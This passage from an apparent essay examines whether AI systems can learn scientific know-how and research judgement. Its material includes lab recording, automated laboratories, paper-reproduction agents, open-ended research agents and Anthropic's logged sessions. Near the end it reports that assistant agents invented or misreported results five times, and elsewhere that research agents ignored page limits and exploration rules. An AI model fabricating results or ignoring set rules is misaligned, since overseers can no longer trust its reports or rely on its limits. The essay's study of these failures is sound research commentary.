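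The control group had search engines, discussion forums and videos, so the trial measured what a model adds to those. In mid-2025 the models added little, for reasons the trial can't identify. The models may have lacked the know-how, the novices may not have known what to ask, or the tasks may need practice that no advice can replace. The Glasgow physicists in Collins's study had the second problem, since they didn't know what to ask about their threads. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

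Models have improved a lot since then, but nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. A better result would still be weak evidence of research taste, because the researchers chose the tasks and the novices only had to carry them out.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. It was the only resource that could show them a procedure being done properly.

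## Recording bench work and running experiments by machine

There are two ways to give an AI system the information that papers leave out. People can record laboratory work in more detail than any paper, or machines can run experiments and collect the results. Recording mainly captures how to carry out an experiment, while automated experiments mainly produce results.

### Filmed methods and shared protocols

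Biologists have been trying to improve on the methods section for 20 years. The New York Times reported in August 2026 that Moshe Pritsker created the journal JoVE in 2006 to publish videos of scientists carrying out complex experiments. In 2014 Lenny Teytelman created protocols.io, a website where scientists share and discuss protocols. Laboratories use it to train new members after the people with the best technique have left.

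The two projects help with different kinds of knowledge on Collins's list. A film can show how hard to shake a tube, which is ostensive knowledge. An online discussion helps with mismatched salience, because a reader who gets stuck can ask about a step the author didn't think needed explaining. But in both cases a scientist decides what to show or write, so anything the scientist does without realising it matters will get in only by luck. A demonstration also usually shows a run that works, so the viewer learns little about how often the procedure fails.

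### Cameras on every scientist

Transfyr, a start-up that announced its work in August 2026 with $25 million in seed funding, tries to avoid this problem by recording everything. In the Cambridge, Massachusetts, laboratory that the newspaper visited, most of the scientists wore small cameras on headbands, and three more cameras filmed each workstation from above. The scientists described their work into microphones instead of keeping notebooks. The system also collects sensor logs from the equipment and tracks supplies, down to the lot numbers on boxes of gloves, in case glove fumes affect an experiment.

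AI models then identify each object and action in the video and write a running description. A typical sentence describes the operator mixing a pellet back into liquid by pipetting it up and down ten times.

The company's best example is Charlie Low, a technician in Jonathan Livny's laboratory at the Broad Institute, whose colleagues admire how reliably her experiments work. When Transfyr recorded technicians from the laboratory extracting RNA from cells, it found that Low let a reaction run for 120 seconds instead of 90. She had been starting her timer after the reaction began, not before, and did not know she was doing anything unusual. The extra time improved the experiment.

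In Collins's classification this is unrecognized knowledge, because Low didn't know that what she was doing mattered. Once someone notices it, anyone can write "wait 120 seconds". The technician who unknowingly skipped two steps of the plasmid prep is a similar case. His laboratory found out without cameras, but presumably most such habits go unnoticed.

The newspaper gives no figures for how much the extra 30 seconds helped or how many times anyone tested it. Those figures matter because a system that records everything will find many differences between scientists. Anna Marie Wagner, one of Transfyr's founders, says the variation is "pretty jaw-dropping" even among well-trained people, and that one researcher may need eight hours for a protocol that takes another six. With so many differences to compare, some will look important by chance, and a laboratory that adopted all of those would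 pick up useless practices faster than before.

The remedy is to test each suspected cause deliberately, which a camera cannot do. If a change raises a procedure's success rate from 60% to 80%, a laboratory would need about 80 runs with the change and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Recordings can help identify which changes are worth testing.

Brian Nosek, who studies replication and has no connection with the company, likes the idea of recording every detail and working out afterwards which ones matter, but he wants evidence that it makes science better. He suggested taking 50 laboratories, tracking half of each lab's experiments, and comparing progress between the tracked and untracked ones. However, scientists would also use what they learn from tracked experiments in the untracked ones, which would make the system look less useful than it is. Assigning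 whole laboratories to one condition or the other would reduce this problem, but an equally precise answer would require more laboratories.

Nobody seems to have published such a test by early October 2026, though Transfyr had been public for only about six weeks.

Collins is optimistic about the project because molecular biology is a mature field. He cautions that the method is "not a silver bullet for scientific problems" and doubts it would reveal much in fields where scientists agree on far less, including on which experiments would teach them something important. For example, video of a physicist building a detector may well show why it works, but won't settle whether it was worth building.

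Constant recording captures failures without anyone having to write them up. That could help a model choose research by teaching it what tends to work, provided the model's developers can get the recordings. Transfyr's clients include a diagnostics company, and businesses have obvious reasons to keep footage of their research private.

### How an automated laboratory learns

A machine that runs its own experiments doesn't depend on people choosing to report their failures. In a closed loop, a program proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the program uses that result to choose the next experiment. The program receives the results and exact conditions of failed runs as well as successful ones.

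King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls such a system a self-driving laboratory if it searches within a defined area, and an "AI Scientist" only if it also forms and revises hypotheses. King's group built early examples of both. A robot called Adam chose and ran experiments to decide between hypotheses about yeast genes, and one called Eve screened compounds for possible drugs.

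*A mobile robotic chemist*, by Burger, Maffettone and Gusev, describes a later robot, at the University of Liverpool, that shows what the loop can do in a narrow area. The robot moved freely around a laboratory looking for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to produce hydrogen from water. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, varying ten factors, and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with.

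The robot used a Bayesian search because testing every combination would have taken too long. Even three settings for each of the ten factors give 59,049 combinations, which would take nearly two years at the robot's rate of 86 a day. A Bayesian search predicts how well each untried mixture will do and how uncertain that prediction is, then picks mixtures with good predicted results or high uncertainty.

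Suppose the robot predicts a score of 10 for mixture A, give or take 1, and 8 for mixture B, give or take 4. One common rule adds the uncertainty to the prediction, giving 11 for A and 12 for B, so the robot tries B. A chemist with one free afternoon would probably try A. Because the robot sometimes tries mixtures with lower predicted scores, it records some of the outcomes that selective labels leave out of human notebooks, but only for mixtures within the range people set.

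### A language model with a laboratory

The Liverpool robot used a specialised search program. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues used a general language model in the same role, connecting OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Everyone on the team worked for either OpenAI or Ginkgo, and both companies had an interest in the result.

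The task was to make protein cheaply without living cells, by adding DNA and other ingredients to the contents of broken-up bacteria. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much each mixture has made. GPT-5 designed the first mixtures using only what it had learned in training. It then received the results and designed more, for six rounds over six months. In all, the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. (R&D World reported 36,000 experiments, a figure that may count repeats.)

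The cheapest mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than a recipe that Olsen and colleagues published in 2025. About half the saving came from the mixture's lower cost and half from its higher yield.

| | Published recipe | Cheapest new mixture | Another new mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per gram, made in a tube | $698 | $422 | $430 |
| Yield in a 2 ml tube (grams per litre) | 2.39 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
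| Yield in a 96-well plate | Not available | 0.66 | 1.52 |
| Yield in a 384-well plate | About 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

The robots did nearly all their testing in the tiny wells of 384-well plates, where the cheapest mixture was barely better than the published recipe. The headline figure comes from larger tubes, filled by hand, in which the same mixture made about ten times as much protein, probably because it got more oxygen. A paper that listed the ingredients but not the container would therefore omit a detail that matters more than most of the ingredients.

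The figures for the published recipe also come from the laboratory that invented it. Some of the 40% may reflect differences in the bacterial extract or in technique rather than the choice of ingredients.

GPT-5 seemed to learn from its results. In the second round, before people had made most of their changes to the set-up, it found cheaper mixtures with similar yields. After the third round, the staff switched to a different DNA template, improved the extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper by Olsen and colleagues. Performance then jumped, but it is impossible to tell how much of that came from learning from failures.

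Before anyone gave GPT-5 the paper by Olsen and colleagues, it had suggested adding several ingredients that turned out to be critical to their recipe, including ribose and potassium phosphate. It also tried nicotinamide, which was not on its priority list, and used it in all of its best mixtures. These choices bear on what a model can work out from text.

From the fourth round on, the records sent to GPT-5 included ingredient lot numbers, errors in dispensing liquids, control sample results, and how long each reaction had actually run. These details, which busy chemists tend not to write down, help distinguish a bad mixture from a bad run. The zeros in AstraZeneca's notebooks often left that unclear.

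### What the robots leave to people

People chose the goal in both laboratories. Air Street Press says the Liverpool robot did not decide which scientific question mattered. In Ginkgo's laboratory, GPT-5 had some influence over the range of the search by proposing new ingredients, which the staff bought when they could. They couldn't buy most of the enzymes it proposed, so those went untested. Software also rejected any design that the equipment could not carry out.

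Automation doesn't make slow experiments fast. OpenAI claims in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories remove it. That is plausible for a reaction that takes 20 hours. But if a mouse study takes two months, a laboratory can fit only three rounds into half a year, no matter how many robots it has. It can run more studies at once, but it must choose all the studies in a round before seeing any of that round's results.

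Robots often do without a hand skill instead of learning it. When identical reactions on the same plate differed by more than 40%, GPT-5 flagged the variation in its notes, but people fixed it. They diluted some ingredients so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, replaced one that tended to form solids, and tested the new solutions by hand. The typical variation fell to 17%. People had redesigned the procedure so that it no longer required a steady hand, which Collins said engineers can do.

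This works well for procedures that people manage to automate. But it means that machines will collect huge numbers of outcomes for experiments that involve moving small amounts of liquid, and few for experiments like hanging a sapphire from a greased thread. King thinks humans are still better at tacit experimental understanding, and at recognising which questions are important rather than just tractable. A model trained mostly on results from robots might become biased towards experiments that robots can do, much as the chemists in Jia and colleagues' study stuck to familiar amines.

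### Can a model learn after its training?

Even if a laboratory sends a model every result, the model may not learn from them as a scientist would. Timothy B. Lee makes this argument in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*. He gave ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an unpublished essay he had written in 2012, and it correctly named him as the author but couldn't explain how it had identified him.

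Lee calls this implicit knowledge and thinks models get nearly all of it in training. After training, a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, no longer change. The model can recognise an author who appears often in its training data, but is much worse at learning the style of a new one. A human scientist, by contrast, keeps forming hunches from each day's experiments.

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks, try to get around this by writing notes to themselves in files. Lee compares them to an office that hires a different temp every week and has each one leave notes for the next. The notes can hold anything the temp can put into words, but hunches are lost when the temp leaves. He concludes that people will have to do the deep thinking for at least the next few years.

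Lee accepts that speed helps the models, because an agent can leave very detailed notes and the next one can read them in seconds. But a better reply is that the files can contain the measurements instead of notes. Even a hunch that no one can put into words came from data, so a model that rereads all the data may form it again. In the experiment by Wang, Liu and colleagues, models ranked changes to a training recipe much better when they could read records of past experiments, with no change to their weights.

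A full experimental record can be too long for a model to consider at once. According to Lee, the limit for a leading model is around a million tokens, or pieces of words. If each of the 29,527 protein mixtures and its result took up 200 tokens, the whole record would come to about six million. A model would have to work from a selection or a summary, and a summary could leave out the pattern that mattered.

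The other reply is to keep fine-tuning the model on new results. Bao and colleagues' success with scientists' ratings suggests that a model can learn judgements this way that nobody has put into words. But developers need enough new data and have to decide to fine-tune, so the model learns in steps rather than continuously. A scientist could form a hunch after three odd results, but fine-tuning on the same three might not teach a model anything useful.

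A compromise that takes less computing is to leave the large model unchanged and train a simpler one on new laboratory results. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, describes EVOLVEpro, which uses a large model trained on protein sequences to represent each protein as a set of numbers. It then trains a simpler model on a small number of laboratory results, picks new proteins to test, and updates the simpler model with what it finds. The new knowledge is stored in the simpler model's weights, so nobody has to write it down.

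Lee is probably right that today's agents are worse than people at learning from a few surprising observations. His argument is weaker for outcome data, which laboratories can store in full. People also struggle to pass on their hunches. Lee says he couldn't write down everything he has learned in 20 years of journalism for another reporter to use. Much of what a senior scientist knows is lost when they retire, whereas a company can copy a fine-tuned model as often as it likes.

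### Proposals to record more of science

Three recent proposals would collect what papers leave out. In *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Ben Reinhardt calls for new laboratories that record everything. Ding wants a network of laboratories with a shared memory. Air Street Press wants a record of the decisions scientists make and the options they reject.

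| | Recording laboratories | Shared network | Decision records |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people would record | All work, from body-camera video to keystrokes | Every experiment, including failures and odd results | The options at each decision, and what happened next |
| Who would do it | Up to 20 new laboratories | Many laboratories, some of them automated | Existing research groups |
| What would persuade them | Public grants | Payment when others use a record | Grant money for testing rejected options |

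Reinhardt's plan is the most expensive, at $2 billion over eight years. Twenty organisations would get $10 million each to try the idea for two years, and the best five would continue for up to six more. The essay gives two figures for the funding of these five, $50 million and $60 million a year each, but only the second brings the total to $2 billion. Reinhardt argues that language models improved so much because they could learn from the whole internet, not just from carefully chosen data, and that AI for science needs similarly broad data.

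Reinhardt's main example is a published recipe for making carbon nanotubes. It gives a temperature and a catalyst but leaves out that the reactor needs three hours to warm up evenly and that residue from the last run affects the yield. Reinhardt calls such details tacit, even though he writes them down himself. A better protocol might record them as well as a body camera would. Cameras would be more useful for recording the troubleshooting he describes, which depends on how things look and sound.

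His laboratories would produce a lot of information about technique, but much less about which projects succeed. Suppose each of the five has 100 researchers who work 2,000 hours a year, and a project takes one researcher two years. In six years they would record six million hours of work but finish only 1,500 projects. A model could learn from the many smaller decisions within those projects, but 1,500 is a small sample for learning which projects are worth starting.

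Reinhardt would remove faces and voices from the data for privacy. That seems necessary, but it would also hide people's identities, and scientists judge a report of failure partly by who is making it. A code number for each person would preserve most of that information. Scientists may also be less willing to try something foolish on camera. Reinhardt would use the two-year trial partly to find out whether they can still be productive under heavy monitoring.

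Ding puts more emphasis on connecting results from different fields. In one invented example, a battery laboratory rejects a compound because not enough of it will dissolve. Another laboratory needs a compound with the same electrical behaviour for a glucose sensor, which can use a much weaker solution. If the battery laboratory had recorded only "failed", nobody would have made the connection.

Ding also warns against storing a computer's prediction as though it were a result. If a simulation gives a material a low score and the record marks it as a failure, later models may keep avoiding a material that nobody has tested. Human laboratories can make the same mistake when their lists of ideas that don't work include ideas nobody has tried.

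Ding proposes paying people who share failures when their records prove useful to someone else. Paying for every failure would encourage laboratories to upload worthless ones and would favour those rich enough to produce the most. But the money would come from users who build on a new protocol, and people most often use a record of failure to decide against a project. A scientist who drops a project after reading a warning saves a year but has no protocol to pay royalties on. Ding admits that identifying which records were decisive is an unsolved problem, and reports no test of the system.

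Recording decisions would cost far less. Air Street Press describes a genome-editing group at Cambridge, led by Alasdair Russell, that has started turning recordings of its discussions into a map of ideas. The map branches when a meeting produces two plausible experiments, and a branch goes dark when people stop working on it. Air Street Press would add what the group knew at the time, what result it expected from each option, how confident it was, what each option would cost, why it chose as it did, and how the result changed its view. Scientists would have to enter their expectations before the result came in, because afterwards they would be tempted to revise them.

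Of the three, this one is aimed most directly at taste, and Air Street Press also proposes a way to test it. Researchers would train one model on papers alone and another on papers plus decision records, then ask both to rank possible experiments in projects that neither had seen. If the records helped only in the laboratory that produced them, they would be useful to that laboratory but would not be evidence of taste that transfers to others. AI companies could probably run this test soonest, because their researchers already work with tools that log what they try.

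## AI research and other computational work, where failures leave digital traces

AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. Training a model takes no manual skill, and a program should behave in much the same way for anyone who has the code, data and settings. Failures also leave more records than they do in chemistry. A failed training run still produces a log of its settings, scores and errors, and researchers who discuss it by message leave a record of the discussion.

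Hand skill and forgetting therefore explain much less of what outsiders don't know about computational work. But papers still leave out choices that a reader would need to know to repeat the work, and the logs of failed runs mostly stay with the people who made them.

### Recovering what a paper leaves out

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, tried to get AI agents to write working code for machine-learning papers without access to the original code. They borrowed Collins's division of tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, but redefined each as the decisions an agent can get right only with certain resources. Each row of the table adds a resource to those in the row above.

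| Kind | Collins's meaning | What the agent needs, according to Li and colleagues | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Things people could tell each other but don't | Related papers and their code | Which parts of an earlier program the new one reuses |
| Somatic | Skill held in the body | The results of running its own program | Whether a training log looks right |
| Collective | Knowledge a person gets only by living in a community | Many similar programs from the same field, and the results of running them | The usual way to prepare the data |

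These definitions guarantee that the problem has a solution, because a decision counts as tacit only if the agent can recover it with all the resources. Knowledge that no amount of code would reveal therefore falls outside all three categories. The categories also depend on the agent, since a weak model may have to run the program to discover something that a stronger model could see in related code. Researchers can still measure how many such decisions an agent recovers, which is hard to do with Collins's versions.

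Their system, PaperRepro, works in four steps:

1. It collects papers that the target paper cites and that have public code. Five language-model reviewers rank them by how relevant their code is, and the system keeps the best, with a preference for papers the reviewers agree about.
2. It splits the target paper's method into components, and decides whether to copy each one from a related program, adapt it, or write it from scratch.
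3. It runs the resulting program, reads the error messages and scores, edits the code, and tries again.
4. It consults notes on common practice. To make these, the system had already reproduced 191 other papers, grouped by method, and recorded practices that kept recurring within a group and improved its results.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time series and graphs. They measured the gap in performance between the agent's program and the official one. If the official program scored 0.80 and the agent's scored 0.72, for instance, the gap would be 10%. A program that didn't run counted as a gap of 100%.

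The average gap was 10.0%, compared with 34.7% for the best earlier system using the same language model. It ranged from 3.3% for long-term forecasting to 25.4% for detecting anomalies. The next table shows the results in two of the fields when the researchers removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version of the system | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.8% | 9.9% |
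| Without analysing which components to reuse | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without the notes on common practice | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without selecting the most relevant papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Without running and repairing the program | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Running the program helped most, because the agent could make its own mistakes and learn from them within hours or days. This gave it less need to learn from other people's mistakes. A biologist whose mouse study takes two months can't learn from mistakes that quickly.

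But some of the benefit probably came from fixing ordinary bugs, since a program that crashes gets the worst possible score. PaperRepro also compared its scores with the paper's during repairs, so it could keep making changes until they were close. Closeness to the original results therefore tends to overstate how much it had understood. Experts who read the code rated it more faithful to the papers than the earlier system's (8.5 out of 10 against 6.2), which is some reassurance.

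The notes on common practice are the most interesting part for the debate about tacit knowledge. Notes written by one model also helped other models, so this collective knowledge could be put into words once somebody had looked at enough programs. In Collins's terms, it seems closer to relational knowledge that nobody had bothered to state. However, the notes only cover how to build methods that already worked well enough to publish, so they are little help in deciding what to try next.

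### Twelve ways to measure the same stars

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, asked agents to reproduce astronomy papers from public data. In 11 of 13 papers from *Nature*, at least one ambiguity forced an agent to make a choice the paper didn't settle. One paper gives three different counts for its set of simulations (330, 1,000 and 200). Others leave out software versions or details of how the astronomers fitted their models.

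Two rounds of checks by different AI models produced these findings, and a human expert reviewed them. Wang, Qi and colleagues warn that some of the problems may come from garbled text or missing supplementary files, so the true number may be lower than 11. But the pattern resembles what the cancer replicators found, in a field where the data are unusually open.

Their main experiment used a 2022 paper by Rix and colleagues about old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The agents reproduced the finding that these stars concentrate towards the centre, but not the size of the concentration, which the paper reports as about 2.7 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light years). The researchers identified three ways to select the stars, two ways to treat the sky near the galactic plane, and a correction that the agents could apply or leave out. They ran all 12 combinations without using the published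 figure as a target. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one was about 2.70.

The correction concerns parallax, a star's apparent shift in position as the Earth goes round the Sun. A star's distance in kiloparsecs is one divided by its parallax in milliarcseconds. Parallaxes measured by the Gaia satellite are slightly too low, and the paper gives a correction of +0.02 milliarcseconds. For a star with a measured parallax of 0.125 milliarcseconds, this small correction changes the distance from 8 kiloparsecs to 6.9.

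The agents had read the number but didn't connect it with the size of the concentration until the 12 results showed how much it mattered.

So this failure was not due to a missing fact, but the paper didn't explain why the correction belonged in that calculation. Wang, Qi and colleagues think an experienced astronomer would have seen the reason intuitively, which is plausible, but no astronomer took the same test. The study also doesn't name the models it used, so it is hard to tell whether today's best models would make the same mistake.

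Matching the published figure isn't strong evidence that the agents found the original method, either. Twelve results spread between 2.16 and 3.53 are on average about 0.12 apart, so one of them would probably be close to any figure in that range. An agent that aims for the published answer, as PaperRepro did, is even more likely to reach it by a different method.

The agents could make up for poor judgement by running all 12 analyses, which takes little more than computer time. This stops working when there are many choices, because ten choices with two options each would give 1,024 combinations.

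### Two research questions and six days

Those agents had a finished paper to follow. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without one, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have drifted from what that model was built for.

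Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and separate funds for experiments. It could search the web, but the original papers weren't available there. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it had been submitted to the conference. Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did the engineering without help, except with one fault in the software that ran them. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Their first ideas were reasonable, and both reviewers recognised them as similar to their own early approaches.

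The agents responded poorly when those ideas didn't work. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on the detector considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours on the basis of small tests, and then argued that no such detector could exist. It had more than 100 hours left but never started again with a new approach. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

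When the team repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw much the same failures, although this agent ran out of money in just over two days.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. The study covered only two projects and used models that are no longer the newest, so it can't settle what AI can do. But the scores were low enough that bias seems unlikely to explain both rejections.

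### Would records of failure have helped?

Missing failure data could explain part of this. Finished papers rarely describe researchers throwing away a month's work, or how many times a good idea failed before it succeeded. A model trained on them might therefore abandon an idea after one weak test, just as someone who didn't know how long the sapphire measurement takes might have given up after 20 poor readings.

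The original researchers also had the kind of private knowledge the objection is about. If the agents' first ideas resembled the researchers' early approaches, the researchers presumably knew how some of those had turned out.

But if the detector agent had been told at the start that all six of its approaches would fail, it would have saved 14 hours out of six days and still needed a seventh idea. A bare list of failures could also have misled it, because its tests were so small that some of the six approaches may not have deserved rejection.

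The agents also had plenty of information about their own failures. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same faults that the human experts did, but the agents didn't deal with them. The agents also broke the page limit and ignored rules about how long to explore, and these failures have nothing to do with what scientists publish. Kirgis and colleagues mention a related experiment by Epoch researchers, in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times. The models could keep notes on what they had learned, but they didn't improve.

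Agents have done much better when they could use a score to see which attempts had failed. Anthropic describes a project from April 2026 on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct answers. A group of Claude agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours. Humans chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, and they had presumably learned from much the same literature as the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested.

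The papers were therefore more likely rejected because the agents were bad at judging their own results and changing course. Missing records could still explain this weakness, if models learn when to give up by reading about people who did. Researchers could check by giving one agent only the question, and another the question plus the authors' notes on everything they tried and dropped. In computational work such notes often exist, at least as old code and messages.

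### Predicting which idea will win

Wen and colleagues showed that training on outcomes can improve a model's ability to pick the better of two AI research ideas. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 only on which idea had won, its accuracy rose from 51.4% to 77.0%. When they trained it on its own written explanations for correct answers, it scored only about 48%. The model learned to choose well without learning to explain its choices, much like a scientist whose good taste is tacit.

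Wen and colleagues asked the models about each pair twice, with the order of the ideas reversed, and counted an answer only if it was right both times. A model that answered at random each time would score 25%, not 50%. The untrained models that scored around 50% may therefore have been somewhat better at judging the pairs than the paper's comparison with random guessing suggests. The human experts answered each pair only once, which if anything made their task easier.

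Published papers contain some information about what doesn't work, but readers have to look past the abstract to find it. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 42.0% on 600 pairs. Its score fell to 38.8% when it could search for related papers but got only their abstracts, and rose to 53.0% when it got summaries of the whole papers. Full papers include comparisons with rival methods and experiments that remove part of a method to see whether it mattered.

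The test on unpublished ideas is the most relevant to failures missing from the published record. Experts in an earlier study had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. People proposed half of the ideas and an AI agent generated the rest. Wen and colleagues had the system predict whether each idea would beat the standard method it was compared with. After they removed ties, the system was right on 21 of 33 ideas.

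This is encouraging because nobody had selected the ideas for working well and the system couldn't have read the results. But with only 33 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 78%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. If most of the new ideas did worse than the standard method, always choosing the standard method would also have scored above 50%.

Later work supports the claim that models can learn this skill, but suggests that it transfers poorly to other fields. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan trained a model with only eight billion parameters on public leaderboards for language tasks. It scored 77.1% on held-out pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The best version of their model scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test set. On newer leaderboards from other fields, such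 as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, no version reached 50%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. Random answers would again score 25%, so the models had some skill in these fields, but much less.

They also tried to make the model explain its answers. One version ended up giving superficial reasons, such as an idea being more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. Its accuracy stayed at about 71%.

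Some newer tests cover single experiments instead of whole ideas. In *rTaste* (2026), six leading models read a recent paper, proposed small follow-up experiments and forecast the results. A separate agent then tried to run every proposal. Reading and searching more widely didn't measurably improve the forecasts. That could be because the literature leaves out the results that matter, or because the models had already learned what it contains. The study had no human baseline and ran each condition only once.

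*TasteVal* (2026) includes a test in which models predict how well a machine-learning experiment will score. A model that predicts accurately could skip experiments with obvious results and use its computing time on uncertain ones. The researchers also reran 24 experiments nine times each with different random starting points, to estimate how much of the result was unpredictable. But they left out experiments that had failed to run properly, so even a test built on complete logs can omit technical failures. Someone planning a project needs to know how common those failures are.

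### Anthropic's logged sessions

Anthropic could test judgement on real projects because its researchers do much of their work in Claude Code, a programming tool that records each session. Air Street Press points out that the reasoning, the wrong turns and the outcome are all in the same place. In biology, by contrast, people might discuss an experiment in a hallway and get the result weeks later from a machine in another room.

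Anthropic used records of research sessions from January to March 2026 to compare its models' suggestions with its researchers' choices. The sessions involved open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. For the 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, a separate Claude acting as judge preferred the suggestions of Claude Mythos Preview, the best model tested, to the researchers' choices 64% of the time.

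Any alternative might look good in this comparison, because every human choice in it had gone badly. To check whether the judge was biased, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it evidently didn't always favour the AI.

How often a model would beat a researcher in ordinary work depends on how often researchers go wrong, so neither figure measures it. Suppose a model won 64% of the time when the researcher was about to take a detour and 20% of the time otherwise. It would win more than half of all decisions only if the researcher was about to take a detour in over two thirds of them. Real sessions also include many moments that are neither clear mistakes nor strong moves. In addition, Anthropic doesn't give the 20% figure separately for Mythos Preview.

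Hindsight probably exaggerates the difference between the two sets. The judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which is the selective labels problem again. An untested suggestion looks better when the judge knows that the researcher's choice failed than when the judge knows that it succeeded.

The models improved on the detours between November 2025 and April 2026. All of them were tested on the same moments, so selecting for bad human choices can't explain the improvement. Better general reasoning or training on more outcomes could explain it.

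### Who holds the logs

The 129 detours are unpublished failures of the kind that AI systems are thought to lack. Anthropic has the full text of each, including what the researcher tried, what happened and how the session recovered. University researchers and models trained only on public text don't have access to these records.

| What the papers leave out | A researcher at the company | A model trained on the company's logs | Outsiders, and models trained on public text |
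|---|---|---|---|
| Settings and code | Can look them up | Could learn them | Can often recover them by trial and error |
| Failed runs | Hears about some | Could learn from nearly all | Have to repeat them |
| Ideas dropped in conversation | Hears about some | Could learn them only if someone typed or recorded them | Seldom hear about them |
| Experiments nobody ran | No result exists | No result exists | No result exists |

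Where work is logged, the biggest gap in knowledge may be between a company that holds the logs and the people and AI systems outside it. Inside the company, a model could have an advantage over the scientists there, because it could learn from every saved session. A scientist hears about perhaps half of what goes wrong in one small group and forgets most of it.

Logs are also recording more of the work. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. One employee said that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and that Claude is faster but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". Each request also leaves know-how in a log that would otherwise have passed between two people. If this becomes normal, people may hear less from their colleagues about what failed, even as the written record of failures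 becomes more complete.

A company that has the logs could train on them, but doesn't necessarily do so. In one article, Anthropic describes using its researchers' sessions to test models but doesn't say whether it also trains on them. A company might hesitate because a model trained on internal projects could reveal its secrets to customers, though it could avoid this by limiting the model to its own staff.

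The logs would also need work before they were good training data. A crash usually produces an error message, so it is easier to identify as a technical failure than a zero in a chemist's notebook. A bug that doesn't stop the run is harder to spot, because the idea being tested just looks bad. Agents can also introduce errors. In the projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, assistant agents invented or misreported results five times. The lead agent caught all five, but only because it had instructions to double-check their work.

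Outsiders can build their own records, as Wang, Liu and colleagues did for changes to training recipes. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes a test of whether models can predict the course of a training run when given a database of earlier runs with similar settings. The runs they try to predict were all logged, whether or not anyone published them.

Running experiments to record how they fail works best when the experiments are small. A university group can train a small model a thousand times and keep every log, but it can't afford to repeat a failure that cost a large company millions of dollars. It might learn about that failure by hiring someone who was there, if that person remembers it and is free to talk about it. British laboratories got some of their knowledge of the TEA laser this way, from people who moved between them.
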